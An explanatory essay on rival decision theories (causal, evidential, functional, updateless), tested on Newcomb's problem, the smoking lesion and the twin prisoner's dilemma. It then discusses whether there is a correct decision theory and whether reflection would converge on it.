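# Is there a correct decision theory, and would reflection converge on it?

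## The rival theories and the problems that divide them

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Its main theories agree about nearly all everyday choices but give opposite answers in a few unusual cases, most of which involve someone who can predict what the agent will do. Some writers hold that one of these theories, or one family of them, is correct, and that careful reasoners who started with very different views would eventually settle on it. Others consider the question open. They think that the newer theories do not yet give an answer in many situations, and that there may be no fact about which theory is right. This last point is a doubt about normative realism, the view that there are facts about what agents should do or believe.

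### Expected value, credence and dominance

The rival theories share most of their framework. An agent chooses among several acts without knowing which of several states of the world is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *utility* of an outcome is a number representing how good she judges it to be. Writers on these problems usually let dollars stand for utility, so $2,000 counts as exactly twice as good as $1,000. The *expected value* of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by the probability of the state that yields it. A ticket that costs $10 and gives a 50% chance of winning $30 has an expected value of $5.

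One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. The rule "never take a dominated act" needs a condition, because it can fail when the choice of act changes how likely the states are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, so he should not study. To use invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and he passes with probability 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, against 30 for not studying, because it makes him more likely to pass.

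So the probability that goes into the average has to be the probability of the state *if the agent performs the act*, and the theories part ways over that "if". Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, though the first toss does nothing to the second. An act can likewise be evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. Should an agent count such evidence in favour of the act? Four theories differ on this, or on what exactly the agent is choosing:

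- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** choose the act that gives the highest expected value once you suppose you have learned that you do it.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** choose as if fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.
- **Updateless decision theory (UDT):** follow the policy that looked best before you made your observations.

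### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) gave philosophers the standard case, named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

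| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers put a figure on it. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy: the probability of a one-boxing forecast given that she one-boxes, and equally of a two-boxing forecast given that she two-boxes. An EDT agent supposes she has learned what she does, and computes:

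- One box: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value when *p* × 2,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) uses an accuracy of 90%, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At 99%, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The threshold is so low only because the visible sum is small compared with the hidden one. With $500,000 in the transparent box, EDT would favour one-boxing only above an accuracy of 0.75.

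A CDT agent reasons from the fact that the predictor has finished. Nothing she does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. Let *q* be her credence that the box is full. Since her act has no influence on the contents, *q* is the same whichever act she considers:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of *q*, and the accuracy *p* does not affect the comparison. CDT agents therefore take both boxes even when the predictor cannot err. Weirich reports Howard Sobel's defence of this choice, which is that someone who one-boxes when facing a perfect predictor gets the million but would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

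Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and expected value, but whether one act dominates another depends on how one divides the world into states. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is correct and $1,001,000 otherwise. The acts and the sums of money are the same, but neither act dominates. The usual rule is to trust dominance only when the probability of each column does not depend on the act, which is the condition the student overlooked. This rule does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because the forecast depends on the act if "depends" means that the act is evidence about the forecast, but not if it means that the act causally influences the forecast.

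### The formulas

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the expected values under EDT, CDT and FDT so that they differ in a single place. In slightly simplified notation:

$$V_{EDT}(a)=\sum_{s\in S}P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

$$V_{CDT}(a)=\sum_{s\in S}P(s\mid do(a))\,u(a,s)$$

$$V_{FDT}(a)=\sum_{s\in S}P(s\mid do(FDT(P,G)=a))\,u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is the act under evaluation, *S* is the set of possible states, *s* is one of them, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. *P* gives the agent's credences. The sign Σ means the sum of the products for all the states. The agent computes *V* for each act and performs the act with the highest value.

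In EDT's formula, *P*(*s* | *a*) is ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence in *s* and *a* together divided by her credence in *a*. It is undefined when her credence in *a* is zero, so an EDT agent cannot evaluate an act she is certain she will not perform.

CDT's formula uses an operator, *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph *G*, whose nodes stand for features of her situation and whose arrows show what influences what. To work out *do*(*a*), she sets the node for her act to *a*, recomputes the nodes downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her act to her winnings but not to the forecast, so the probability of a full box stays at *q* whichever act she considers.

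FDT performs the same surgery on a different node. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose the theory and ask the agent to think of her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs as input and outputs an act. The node *FDT*(*P*, *G*) represents the function's output given her credences *P* and her graph *G*. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both her act and the forecast, since a good predictor works out what the function will yield. Setting the node to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT, although the agent calculates them by intervening rather than conditioning.

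Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between processes whose outputs match because they compute the same function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent and a predictor's accurate model of her are related in the same way. They take the graph of these dependencies as given, and how an agent could find out which processes compute her function remains an open problem for the theory.

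FDT sometimes recommends taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both, because the predictor would have made the same prediction whatever her decision procedure had output.

When the act causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world, all three formulas give the same number, so the example of the student and his exam cannot test which theory is right. The general foundations of expected value don't settle the question either. James Joyce proved in 1999 that any agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms maximises expected value in some sense, but his theorem leaves open how she should assess what would happen if she performed an act. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as another way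 to make that assessment.

UDT changes what the agent chooses. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts there are four policies. CDT and EDT agents first revise their credences in the light of what they observe, and then compare acts. A UDT agent compares whole policies using the credences she had before observing anything, picks the best one, and then does what it prescribes for the observation she receives. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as:

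$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

*E* is one way the world might run from start to finish, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that it runs that way if the agent's algorithm implements *f*. An agent who receives input *X* performs *f*\*(*X*), where *f*\* is the policy with the highest value.

In most situations this leads to the same act as revising one's credences and then choosing. The two methods can recommend different acts when someone else responds to what the agent *would* do after an observation she might never make. The best policy may then include an act that looks like a plain loss when she has to perform it. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares write it, is close to UDT. Their full formula treats an observation as a further input to the decision function, whereas a CDT agent would use it to revise her credences. They remark that their preferred version ranks policies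 instead of acts.

### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT agree on Newcomb's problem, so telling them apart requires a case with a correlation that neither prediction nor shared reasoning explains. Nozick gave such a case in 1969, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that tends to occur with an academic bent. Joe would prefer an academic career, but he notices that choosing athletics would be evidence that he is Tom's son and so does not carry the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason.

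The smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980, has the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

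In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) pointed out the parallel with Newcomb's problem. Refraining corresponds to one-boxing, smoking to two-boxing, and not getting cancer to the full box, with the same payoffs. If smokers all have the lesion and abstainers all lack it, EDT's formula gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the EDT agent refrains. The CDT agent holds her chance of cancer fixed, sees that smoking adds $1,000 whatever that chance is, and smokes. Gibbard and Harper inferred that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

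Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. FDT yields the combination that Gibbard and Harper ruled out, since its agent smokes in the lesion problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They argue that a predictor models the agent's reasoning, whereas a lesion does not. In the FDT agent's causal graph, setting the output of her decision function to "smoke" changes her act but not her arteries, so she smokes.

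The smoking lesion case is less clear-cut than its textbook role suggests. To state it exactly, Yudkowsky and Soares had to suppose that the lesion gives the agent one of two sets of desires and that she cannot tell which set she has. They calculate that smoking is then better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, because the function she is evaluating controls what she does only if she has it. The philosopher Ellery Eells had objected in 1984 that such ignorance of one's own desires is contrived. An agent who notices her craving already has the evidence that smoking would have given her, so even an EDT agent can smoke. This reply, the "tickle defence", can also lead the EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wanted EDT to favour one-boxing.

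Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case is contrived. They add that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation the agent relies on would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and keep it for its historical importance. "EDT refrains" therefore describes what the plain formula recommends given the stated probabilities, and some defenders of EDT do not accept that verdict.

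### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players are psychological twins who reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know this.

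A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect in the other room. Defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. An FDT agent also cooperates, reasoning that the same function determines the choice in both rooms, so the twins will either both cooperate or both defect. If the twins are EDT or FDT agents, each leaves with $1,000,000.

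David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and the agent's four possible payoffs match the earlier table cell for cell. If the other player is an imperfect copy who matches her choice with probability *p*, EDT favours cooperation when *p* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as before. The problem requires only another agent who thinks in the same way, so the predictor, the most fanciful part of Nozick's story, is dispensable.

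Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the dominance argument for defecting restates CDT and so gives it no independent support. The argument compares the agent's two acts while holding the twin's act fixed, which is how CDT constructs its hypothetical cases. If we instead hold fixed that the two choices match, switching from cooperating to defecting turns $1,000,000 into $1,000, and cooperation dominates. Weirich states the causal side's view of the same facts, that cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

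The answers in the three cases, and the reasons for them, are these:

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Take both boxes: the act cannot alter the contents | Take one box: doing so is evidence that the box is full | Take one box: the forecast depends on the same function as the act |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke: smoking has no effect on cancer | Refrain: smoking is evidence of the lesion | Smoke: the lesion does not depend on the agent's function |
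| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect: the act has no effect on the copy | Cooperate: doing so is evidence that the copy cooperates | Cooperate: both players' acts come from one function |

UDT doesn't need a separate column. In all three cases the agent observes nothing before choosing, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act.

### Where the theories came from

The evidential theory came first. In Leonard Savage's framework of the 1950s, each state had one probability, whatever the agent did. Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory of 1965 used conditional probabilities to let the probability of a state vary with the act, which handles cases like the student's exam. Nozick's 1969 paper showed that the theory also counts correlations that the agent's act does not cause.

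The causal theories were a response to the older, evidential theory. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state conditional on an act with the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if the agent were to do this, that state would obtain". Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in print. They distinguished an act's value as news from its effectiveness in getting the agent what she wants, and argued that rational choice should be based on effectiveness. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis charged the older theory with "an irrational policy of managing the news".

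Stalnaker's conditionals are hard to apply to chance events. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no truth about whether it would have landed heads. Skyrms and Lewis each developed a version of CDT that avoids these conditionals. Lewis has the agent divide her credence among *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete specification of whether and how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts. She then averages the utility of an act over those hypotheses. The versions of CDT agree about Newcomb's problem.

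The *logical decision theories*, the family that includes FDT and UDT, developed largely outside university philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed what he called timeless decision theory on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, but had not published it. Wei Dai saw little hope that he would do so soon and proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code *S* and an input *X*, and to choose an output. The consequences of that choice include what happens in every program that runs *S* on *X* or something logically equivalent. Others later named the idea "updateless", and a follow-up post by Dai moved the choice from single outputs to whole policies.

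Yudkowsky published his own account, timeless decision theory, in 2010. As the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes it, the theory adds to the agent's causal model a node for the logical output of her algorithm, which affects both the prediction and the act. FDT adopted this approach. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented FDT in 2017 as a single rule for all such problems, and named the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who had explored similar ideas. Ben Levinstein and Soares made the case for FDT to academic philosophers in 2020. They conceded that a full statement of the theory still needs an account of what would be true if a given function had a different output and a measure of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as linked, and that nobody has supplied either.

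## What it would mean for a decision theory to be correct

A supporter of CDT and a supporter of FDT can agree about everything that happens when an agent faces Newcomb's problem, including how much money she takes home. If they still disagree about which theory is correct, they owe an account of what "correct" means. Writers on these theories have had three different questions in mind, often without saying which:

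- Which act is rational? An answer to this is a *criterion of rightness*, a standard that says which act is rational whether or not anyone deliberates by it.
- Which algorithm does best if someone builds or adopts it? An answer to this is a *decision procedure*, a method that an agent actually runs to choose.
- Which theory would an ideal reasoner end up accepting? An answer to this is a forecast of where long and careful thought leads.

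### Criteria and procedures

A criterion for right action can be a poor procedure for making decisions. Utilitarianism, for example, is the moral view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. But adding up everyone's well-being before each act takes too long, and people react badly to friends who decide how to treat them by calculation. A utilitarian can therefore consistently advise people to follow simpler rules.

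CDT has the same feature. Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT as a criterion has to install a fixed program in a machine. A predictor with 99% accuracy will later inspect the program and fill the boxes accordingly. Her choice of program influences the prediction, so by CDT the expected payoff is $990,000 for a one-boxing program and $11,000 for a two-boxing program. She installs the one-boxing program. When the machine takes one box, she can still say that this act forgoes $1,000, because the machine's choice can no longer change the contents.

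In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) considers AI systems that will operate among predictors and cannot modify themselves. He thinks it safe to say that a causal decision theorist would not recommend giving them an algorithm that performs only the acts CDT endorses. He also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which nobody could perform only those acts. The predictor is perfect, and before it makes its prediction the agent can have brain surgery that commits her to one-boxing. Refusing the surgery is a mistake by CDT's standard, because the surgery would cause the opaque box to be full. But if she has the surgery, she will later take only one box, which is also a mistake by that standard.

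Garfinkel complains that writing on FDT moves back and forth between the two questions. People can compare algorithms by their performance once they agree on how to measure it, but they can't compare claims about which acts are rational this way, because nobody runs a claim. He suspects that this switching, which the philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised, partly explains why FDT has made little headway among academic decision theorists.

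Someone might connect the two questions by holding that no criterion is correct if it tells people not to adopt the procedure that always satisfies it. The engineer's choice of program counts against CDT given that premise, but otherwise has no bearing on whether two-boxing is rational. Supporters of CDT can appeal to a competing premise, that it is never rational to do something certain to make things worse. Both premises are plausible, and the facts about programs and payouts don't show which one to accept.

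The question about ideal reasoners depends on what "ideal" means. If an ideal reasoner is by definition someone who reasons correctly, it is trivial that she would accept the correct theory if there is one. If she is someone with specified traits, such as perfect memory, unlimited time and no errors in arithmetic, a prediction about which theory she would accept could turn out wrong, but nothing guarantees that the theory she accepts is true.

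### Truth and convergence

Whether there is a fact about which decision theory is correct is a separate question from whether careful reasoners would come to agree on one. People can fail to believe something true. Garfinkel's example is that the universe is billions of years old, which not everyone believes. People can also agree about something for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The two questions therefore have four possible combinations of answers.

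There may be a fact about which decision theory is correct, and reflection may find it. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (Dai, 2014) describes a universe with facts about what to prefer, which decision theory to use and which prior to hold. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before she has any evidence. In that universe, species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover all of these facts.

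There may be a correct decision theory even if reflection would not lead us to it. Suppose that two-boxing is rational, but predictors are common and communities of one-boxers grow rich. These communities establish most of the universities and teach the next generation. Their philosophers could reflect for centuries, agree that one-boxing is rational, and all be wrong. They could also fail to find the correct theory because they never agree.

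People might agree on a decision theory even if there is no fact about which one is correct. One reader of Dai's list pointed out that intelligent beings might share preferences because of how they evolved, with no fact about what they ought to prefer. Their intuitions about predictors could be alike for the same reason. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay, who rejects normative realism, imagines a world in which every normative disagreement ends once someone clears up the misunderstandings behind it. The commenter calls this a very ambitious hypothesis, but an anti-realist can state and test it.

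Finally, there may be no fact about which decision theory is correct, and reflection may not lead to agreement either. In Dai's example, which concerns values, the outcome of someone's reflection might depend on whether she drank coffee before she started, or on the order in which she met the arguments. If verdicts on Newcomb's problem were this sensitive, and nothing made any of them right, reasoners would reach different verdicts and none of them would be mistaken.

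Agreement on a decision theory is evidence that there is a fact about which theory is correct only to the extent that the agreement would be surprising if there were no such fact. Agreement between beings with separate origins would be stronger evidence than agreement between people who have read the same books and argued on the same forum.

Dai's list has six entries, all of which he regards as plausible. Two include facts about what everyone should value. Three others exclude those facts but include facts about rationality, so one decision theory could be right even for agents who want entirely different things. In the last, there are no normative facts at all. Dai says this could happen if, for example, no decision theory does better than every other in every situation and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to determine which one "wins" overall.

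The example has some support. In 2025 a reader of the list quoted a paper by Joar Skalse that presents a general scheme for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. Another reader argued similarly that, for any theory, we can imagine a world in which a powerful being instantly destroys whoever uses it. This shows that no theory does best in every world, but there could still be a normative fact about which theory is correct, unless a correct theory would have to do best in every world. As an alternative to that requirement, the second reader suggested weighting the possible worlds and scoring each theory across all of them. The choice of weights would then need a justification.

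The position in the middle of the list is popular. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Dai objected that few people deny every kind of normative fact. He said people are more often realists about rationality but anti-realists, subjectivists or relativists about morality. Garfinkel replied that this combination is less stable than it looks. The usual objections to moral facts are that they would be strange things for the world to contain and that nobody can explain how we would know about them. A fact that everyone should follow CDT would be just as strange, and just as hard to know, as a fact that everyone should promote happiness.

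### The analogy with physics

Many people who expect to discover a correct decision theory have in mind the history of physics, in which vague ideas about pushing and falling developed into exact quantities. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, described this expectation in 2018 in order to argue against it. He compared momentum with biological fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the organism's entire body, genes and environment. Ngo wrote that people who think rationality resembles momentum will find it natural to think that there is an "ideal" decision theory and that an idealised process of reflection would converge.

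Ngo thought that rationality was more like fitness, because the intelligence of humans, animals and artificial neural networks is messy, and so are our concepts for describing it. One counterargument is that humans reason well about matters they did not evolve to deal with, which suggests some simple general principle. Ngo answered that an animal can also thrive in an environment new to its species, and this does not make fitness any easier to formalise. He did not claim to have refuted the momentum view. In a discussion of the post, he said he was sceptical of it by default, since most things are hard to formalise.

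Ngo has since changed his mind and now says he endorses something very close to the view he criticised, though he would need to reread his post to say exactly how close. He also says that researchers should treat ethics and sociology much more like physics. His reversal is interesting because he had stated the opposing case so clearly, but it adds little to the argument because his note reporting it includes no detailed reasons.

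Probability theory is a closer parallel than physics because, like decision theory, it concerns how to think. Mathematicians found a small set of axioms that captured most of what was sound in loose judgements about chance. Many people now regard other ways of assigning and revising degrees of belief as errors. If reasoning about evidence turned out to have a compact and correct theory, reasoning about action might have one as well.

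The analogy supports the claim that an exact and useful theory exists. It may not support normative realism, since Garfinkel notes that there could be a simple and powerful theory of intelligence even if no one *should* do anything. A commenter on his essay distinguished two claims about Bayesianism, the view that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and change with evidence by Bayes' rule. The first is that, given unlimited computing power, Bayesian reasoning helps an agent understand the world better than any other method. The second is that agents should be Bayesians whatever their goals. The commenter thought that many people would defend the first claim, which is empirical, but few would defend the second.

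Garfinkel answered with two sentences. The first, "Bayesian updating has a certain convergence property, given infinite experience and infinite computing power", is a theorem. The second, "So if you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian", goes beyond the theorem, although it looks like a practical restatement of it. Someone could coherently accept the theorem and reject the advice, on the ground that people with finite lives should use a more cautious rule that protects them from especially bad errors. The commenter replied that the extra content is a hidden empirical assumption that rough approximations to Bayesian reasoning also work well in practice.

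That reply is reasonable for Bayesianism, where nobody fully knows how well the approximations work. It is harder to use for Newcomb's problem, because the description of the problem leaves nothing empirical to find out. Garfinkel considers three questions that supporters of CDT and EDT might disagree about, and they give the same answer to each. Given that the agent takes one box, she will most likely receive a million dollars. She would get more if she took both boxes and everything else at that moment, including the contents, stayed the same. She would not get more if she had been born a two-boxer and everything else at her birth had been the same. Both sides also agree about how any given agent will behave and what will follow, so no experiment could show which theory is correct. If any fact is left for them to disagree about, it is normative.

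### Deliberation and its presuppositions

One argument for taking such facts seriously starts from how people deliberate. Garfinkel opens his essay by observing that people who ask "What should I do?" reason as though the question has an answer, and David Enoch discusses the point at length in *Taking Morality Seriously*. Enoch describes a woman who finds a legal career less exciting than she once did and still dreams of studying philosophy. She asks whether she would be happy as a lawyer, what she would earn, how much political difference she could make and how disappointed her father would be. After answering all of this, she still has to ask what it makes most sense to do. The decision is up to her, but which decision makes the most sense is not, and she experiences herself as trying to discover an answer rather than create one. She could stop deliberating about her career, but she could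 hardly stop deliberating altogether. Enoch suggests that we are essentially deliberative creatures, so we cannot avoid assuming that such questions have answers.

If this is right, a person who wonders whether to take one box or two already assumes that some answers are better than others. But the argument is about what people assume when they deliberate, and an assumption they can't avoid might still be false. The argument also doesn't establish that there is a single correct theory. Enoch allows that the answers may be vague or partly indeterminate, and requires only that some be better than others. That requirement could be met even if one-boxing and two-boxing were equally reasonable, as long as taking neither box was less reasonable.

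Garfinkel himself sympathizes with realism largely because, he argues, people who rejected it and took the rejection to heart would have little left to say or think about anything. They could express attitudes and make claims about the world, but without any belief that others should agree. He adds that anti-realism undermines itself, because if there are no facts about what anyone should believe, then it isn't a fact that anyone should believe anti-realism. The philosopher Derek Parfit, on whose *On What Matters* Garfinkel mainly relies, similarly argued that we could not have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, because our having those reasons would itself be a normative truth. Parfit granted that this might not refute the sceptic, since some sceptical arguments might succeed even if they undermined themselves. An anti-realist can also say that she finds the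 arguments persuasive without claiming that anyone should. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay recommends this, and predicts that people who give up "objective reasons" will find that they still care about nearly everything that used to feel like a reason.

### Eight meanings of "better"

In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Gerdes argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is best. He likens the dispute to an argument over the best programming language rather than a disagreement about the chemical structure of benzene. Computer scientists have several formal models of computation, such as Turing machines and register machines, and use whichever suits the task without asking which is true. He sees no reason to treat decision theories differently.

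Gerdes starts from the natural suggestion that one theory is better than another if the choices it recommends lead to better outcomes. An agent in the physical world will do whatever her make-up and the laws of physics determine, so to compare her options is to ask what would happen if something were different. Gerdes lists eight ways to fill in that "something", and in Newcomb's problem they lead to different answers:

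- Suppose a miracle overrides the agent's make-up at the moment of choice. The predictor worked from that make-up, so its forecast stays as it was, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.
- Compare the people who actually take one box with the people who actually take both. The one-boxers are richer, which is how EDT ranks the acts.
- Suppose the miracle happens earlier, when the agent's make-up is being settled. The predictor then reads the altered make-up, and one-boxing is better.
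- Compare agents who consciously apply a theory, as opposed to agents whose acts happen to agree with it. The ranking now depends on whether the world contains demons who punish people for applying that theory.

The remaining versions concern which theory an agent is inclined to adopt after considering it, and which theory programmers use when they write an agent's code. Gerdes argues that once someone has specified which comparison she intends, there is nothing left to debate, because the winner follows from the definition. He does not claim to have proved that there is no fact about which theory is correct, since philosophers might still find a precise criterion hidden in how competent speakers use words like "rational". But he thinks such a discovery would tell us about our language and nothing significant about the world.

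The list is strong evidence that "leads to better outcomes" has several meanings. A realist can accept this and still reject Gerdes's starting point. For the realist, "rational" does not mean "leads to better outcomes" in any of the eight senses, and the correct theory is the one that identifies which comparison a rational agent ought to use. Gerdes would reply that the burden of proof is on the realist, who is positing something beyond all the comparisons that people can define, and the argument between them roughly stops there.

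Gerdes also argues that Newcomb's problem is defective because it treats the agent as free to choose while assuming that her choice was predictable. He compares it to a fall from the top of the Empire State Building. A theory that recommended floating gently to the ground would give excellent results if followed, but nobody would count this in its favour, because floating is not available. The comments on his essay answer this well. If someone could float to the ground, she should, and a theory is not at fault for handling a case that never comes up. As for predictability, a self-driving car decides when to brake even though its code and sensors settle what it will do. Its decision affects what happens on the road, and anyone who reads the code can see how the car reaches it.

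Another comment uses Gerdes's own comparison to argue against him. Computer scientists study when two models of computation are equivalent and when one is more powerful, so some models are better than others in a precise sense. Decision theories might have a similar partial ranking. A later commenter answered that a ranking needs a standard of evaluation, and that people agree to compare models of computation by what they can compute but disagree about the standard for decision theories.

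### Evolution, and what "should" could mean

If there are facts about rational choice beyond the facts about what causes what and who gets paid, how would anyone come to know them? In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped our brains but did not and could not select directly for accurate intuitions about normative facts. Realists then have great difficulty explaining why our intuitions should match those facts at all. Garfinkel, though sympathetic to realism, writes that this argument "pretty much just seems to work to me". The argument is compatible with normative facts existing undetected, the second of the four possibilities above, but he thinks most people would find this absurd.

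Natural selection favours creatures that get what they need, so it would have favoured sensible choice in general. But it would not have favoured any one of CDT, EDT and FDT over the others, because they recommend the same acts in nearly all of everyday life, including finding food and avoiding predators. If so, intuitions about perfect predictors and exact copies are among those that Street's argument threatens most.

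A realist could avoid the problem by defining "should" in ordinary, measurable terms. Some of Yudkowsky's early writing suggests that "an agent should do X" means that someone acting in a winning way would do X. If "should" meant this, people could find out what they should do by observing who wins.

Parfit's triviality objection is aimed at definitions of this kind. Garfinkel illustrates it with a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. If the man accepts a year of certain torture, the devil will give him a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning a lollipop and a trillion years of pleasure as intense as the torture. The expected value of the trillion years exactly offsets the year of torture, so the chance of a lollipop makes the offer's expected value positive. One decision theorist says that he should accept because expected value is what matters, and another says that he should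 refuse because he is nearly certain to suffer horribly for nothing.

These two theorists appear to disagree about whether he should accept the gamble. If "he should accept" meant "accepting maximises expected value", the first would have uttered a tautology and the second would have made an elementary mistake in arithmetic. Defining it as "someone acting in a winning way would accept" is too vague to settle the case, because the gamble might win but will probably lose. Making that definition precise, as "accepting maximises expected winning", brings back the tautology.

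In the comments, Dai raised the related difficulty that the person who wins the most may simply be the luckiest. If there are many worlds, and the same policy wins in some and loses in others, we need a way to weight the worlds before we can say who wins overall, and the right weighting may itself be a normative fact. Garfinkel added that the axioms of expected utility theory don't solve this problem, because they only require an agent to maximise the expected value of *some* function. An agent who maximises the expected square root of how desirable an outcome is satisfies them too.

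Street's and Parfit's arguments together present the realist with a dilemma. If facts about rationality are measurable facts about success, people can discover them, but decision theorists seem to be arguing about something else. If they are facts of some further kind, they may be what decision theorists are arguing about, but it is unclear how anyone could discover them. The realist can still say that the arguments for a particular theory are good and that we recognise this when we think them through, as we do in mathematics. She must then explain how we recognise it, and Garfinkel says he knows of no attempt to answer Street that has truly succeeded.

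### Progress without a single fact

Several commenters held that research on decision theory could succeed whether or not realism is true. Jessica, a commenter on Gerdes's essay, answered the benzene contrast with an earlier example from chemistry. Before anyone knew about elements and molecules, people had metalworking, distillation, alchemy and the four classical elements, each of which was useful for something. They might have believed there was no best way to think about materials, but modern chemistry proved far more accurate and useful than everything before it. Jessica argued that probability theory, expected utility and the Nash equilibrium have already done something like this for decision theory, and took the present confusion, together with recent advances such as UDT, as signs that more such discoveries will come.

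Another commenter replied that chemistry did not settle what matter ultimately is, and that the question moved to physics, where it remains open. A more damaging reply was that the comparison works only if the purpose of decision theory is to build useful agents or make good predictions, since chemistry was vindicated by its usefulness. Much of the discussion does not seem to have either purpose. For example, people argue that EDT gives them a reason to cooperate with similar beings elsewhere in the multiverse. They appear to be claiming that rationality requires this of them, not that it is a handy way to model an agent.

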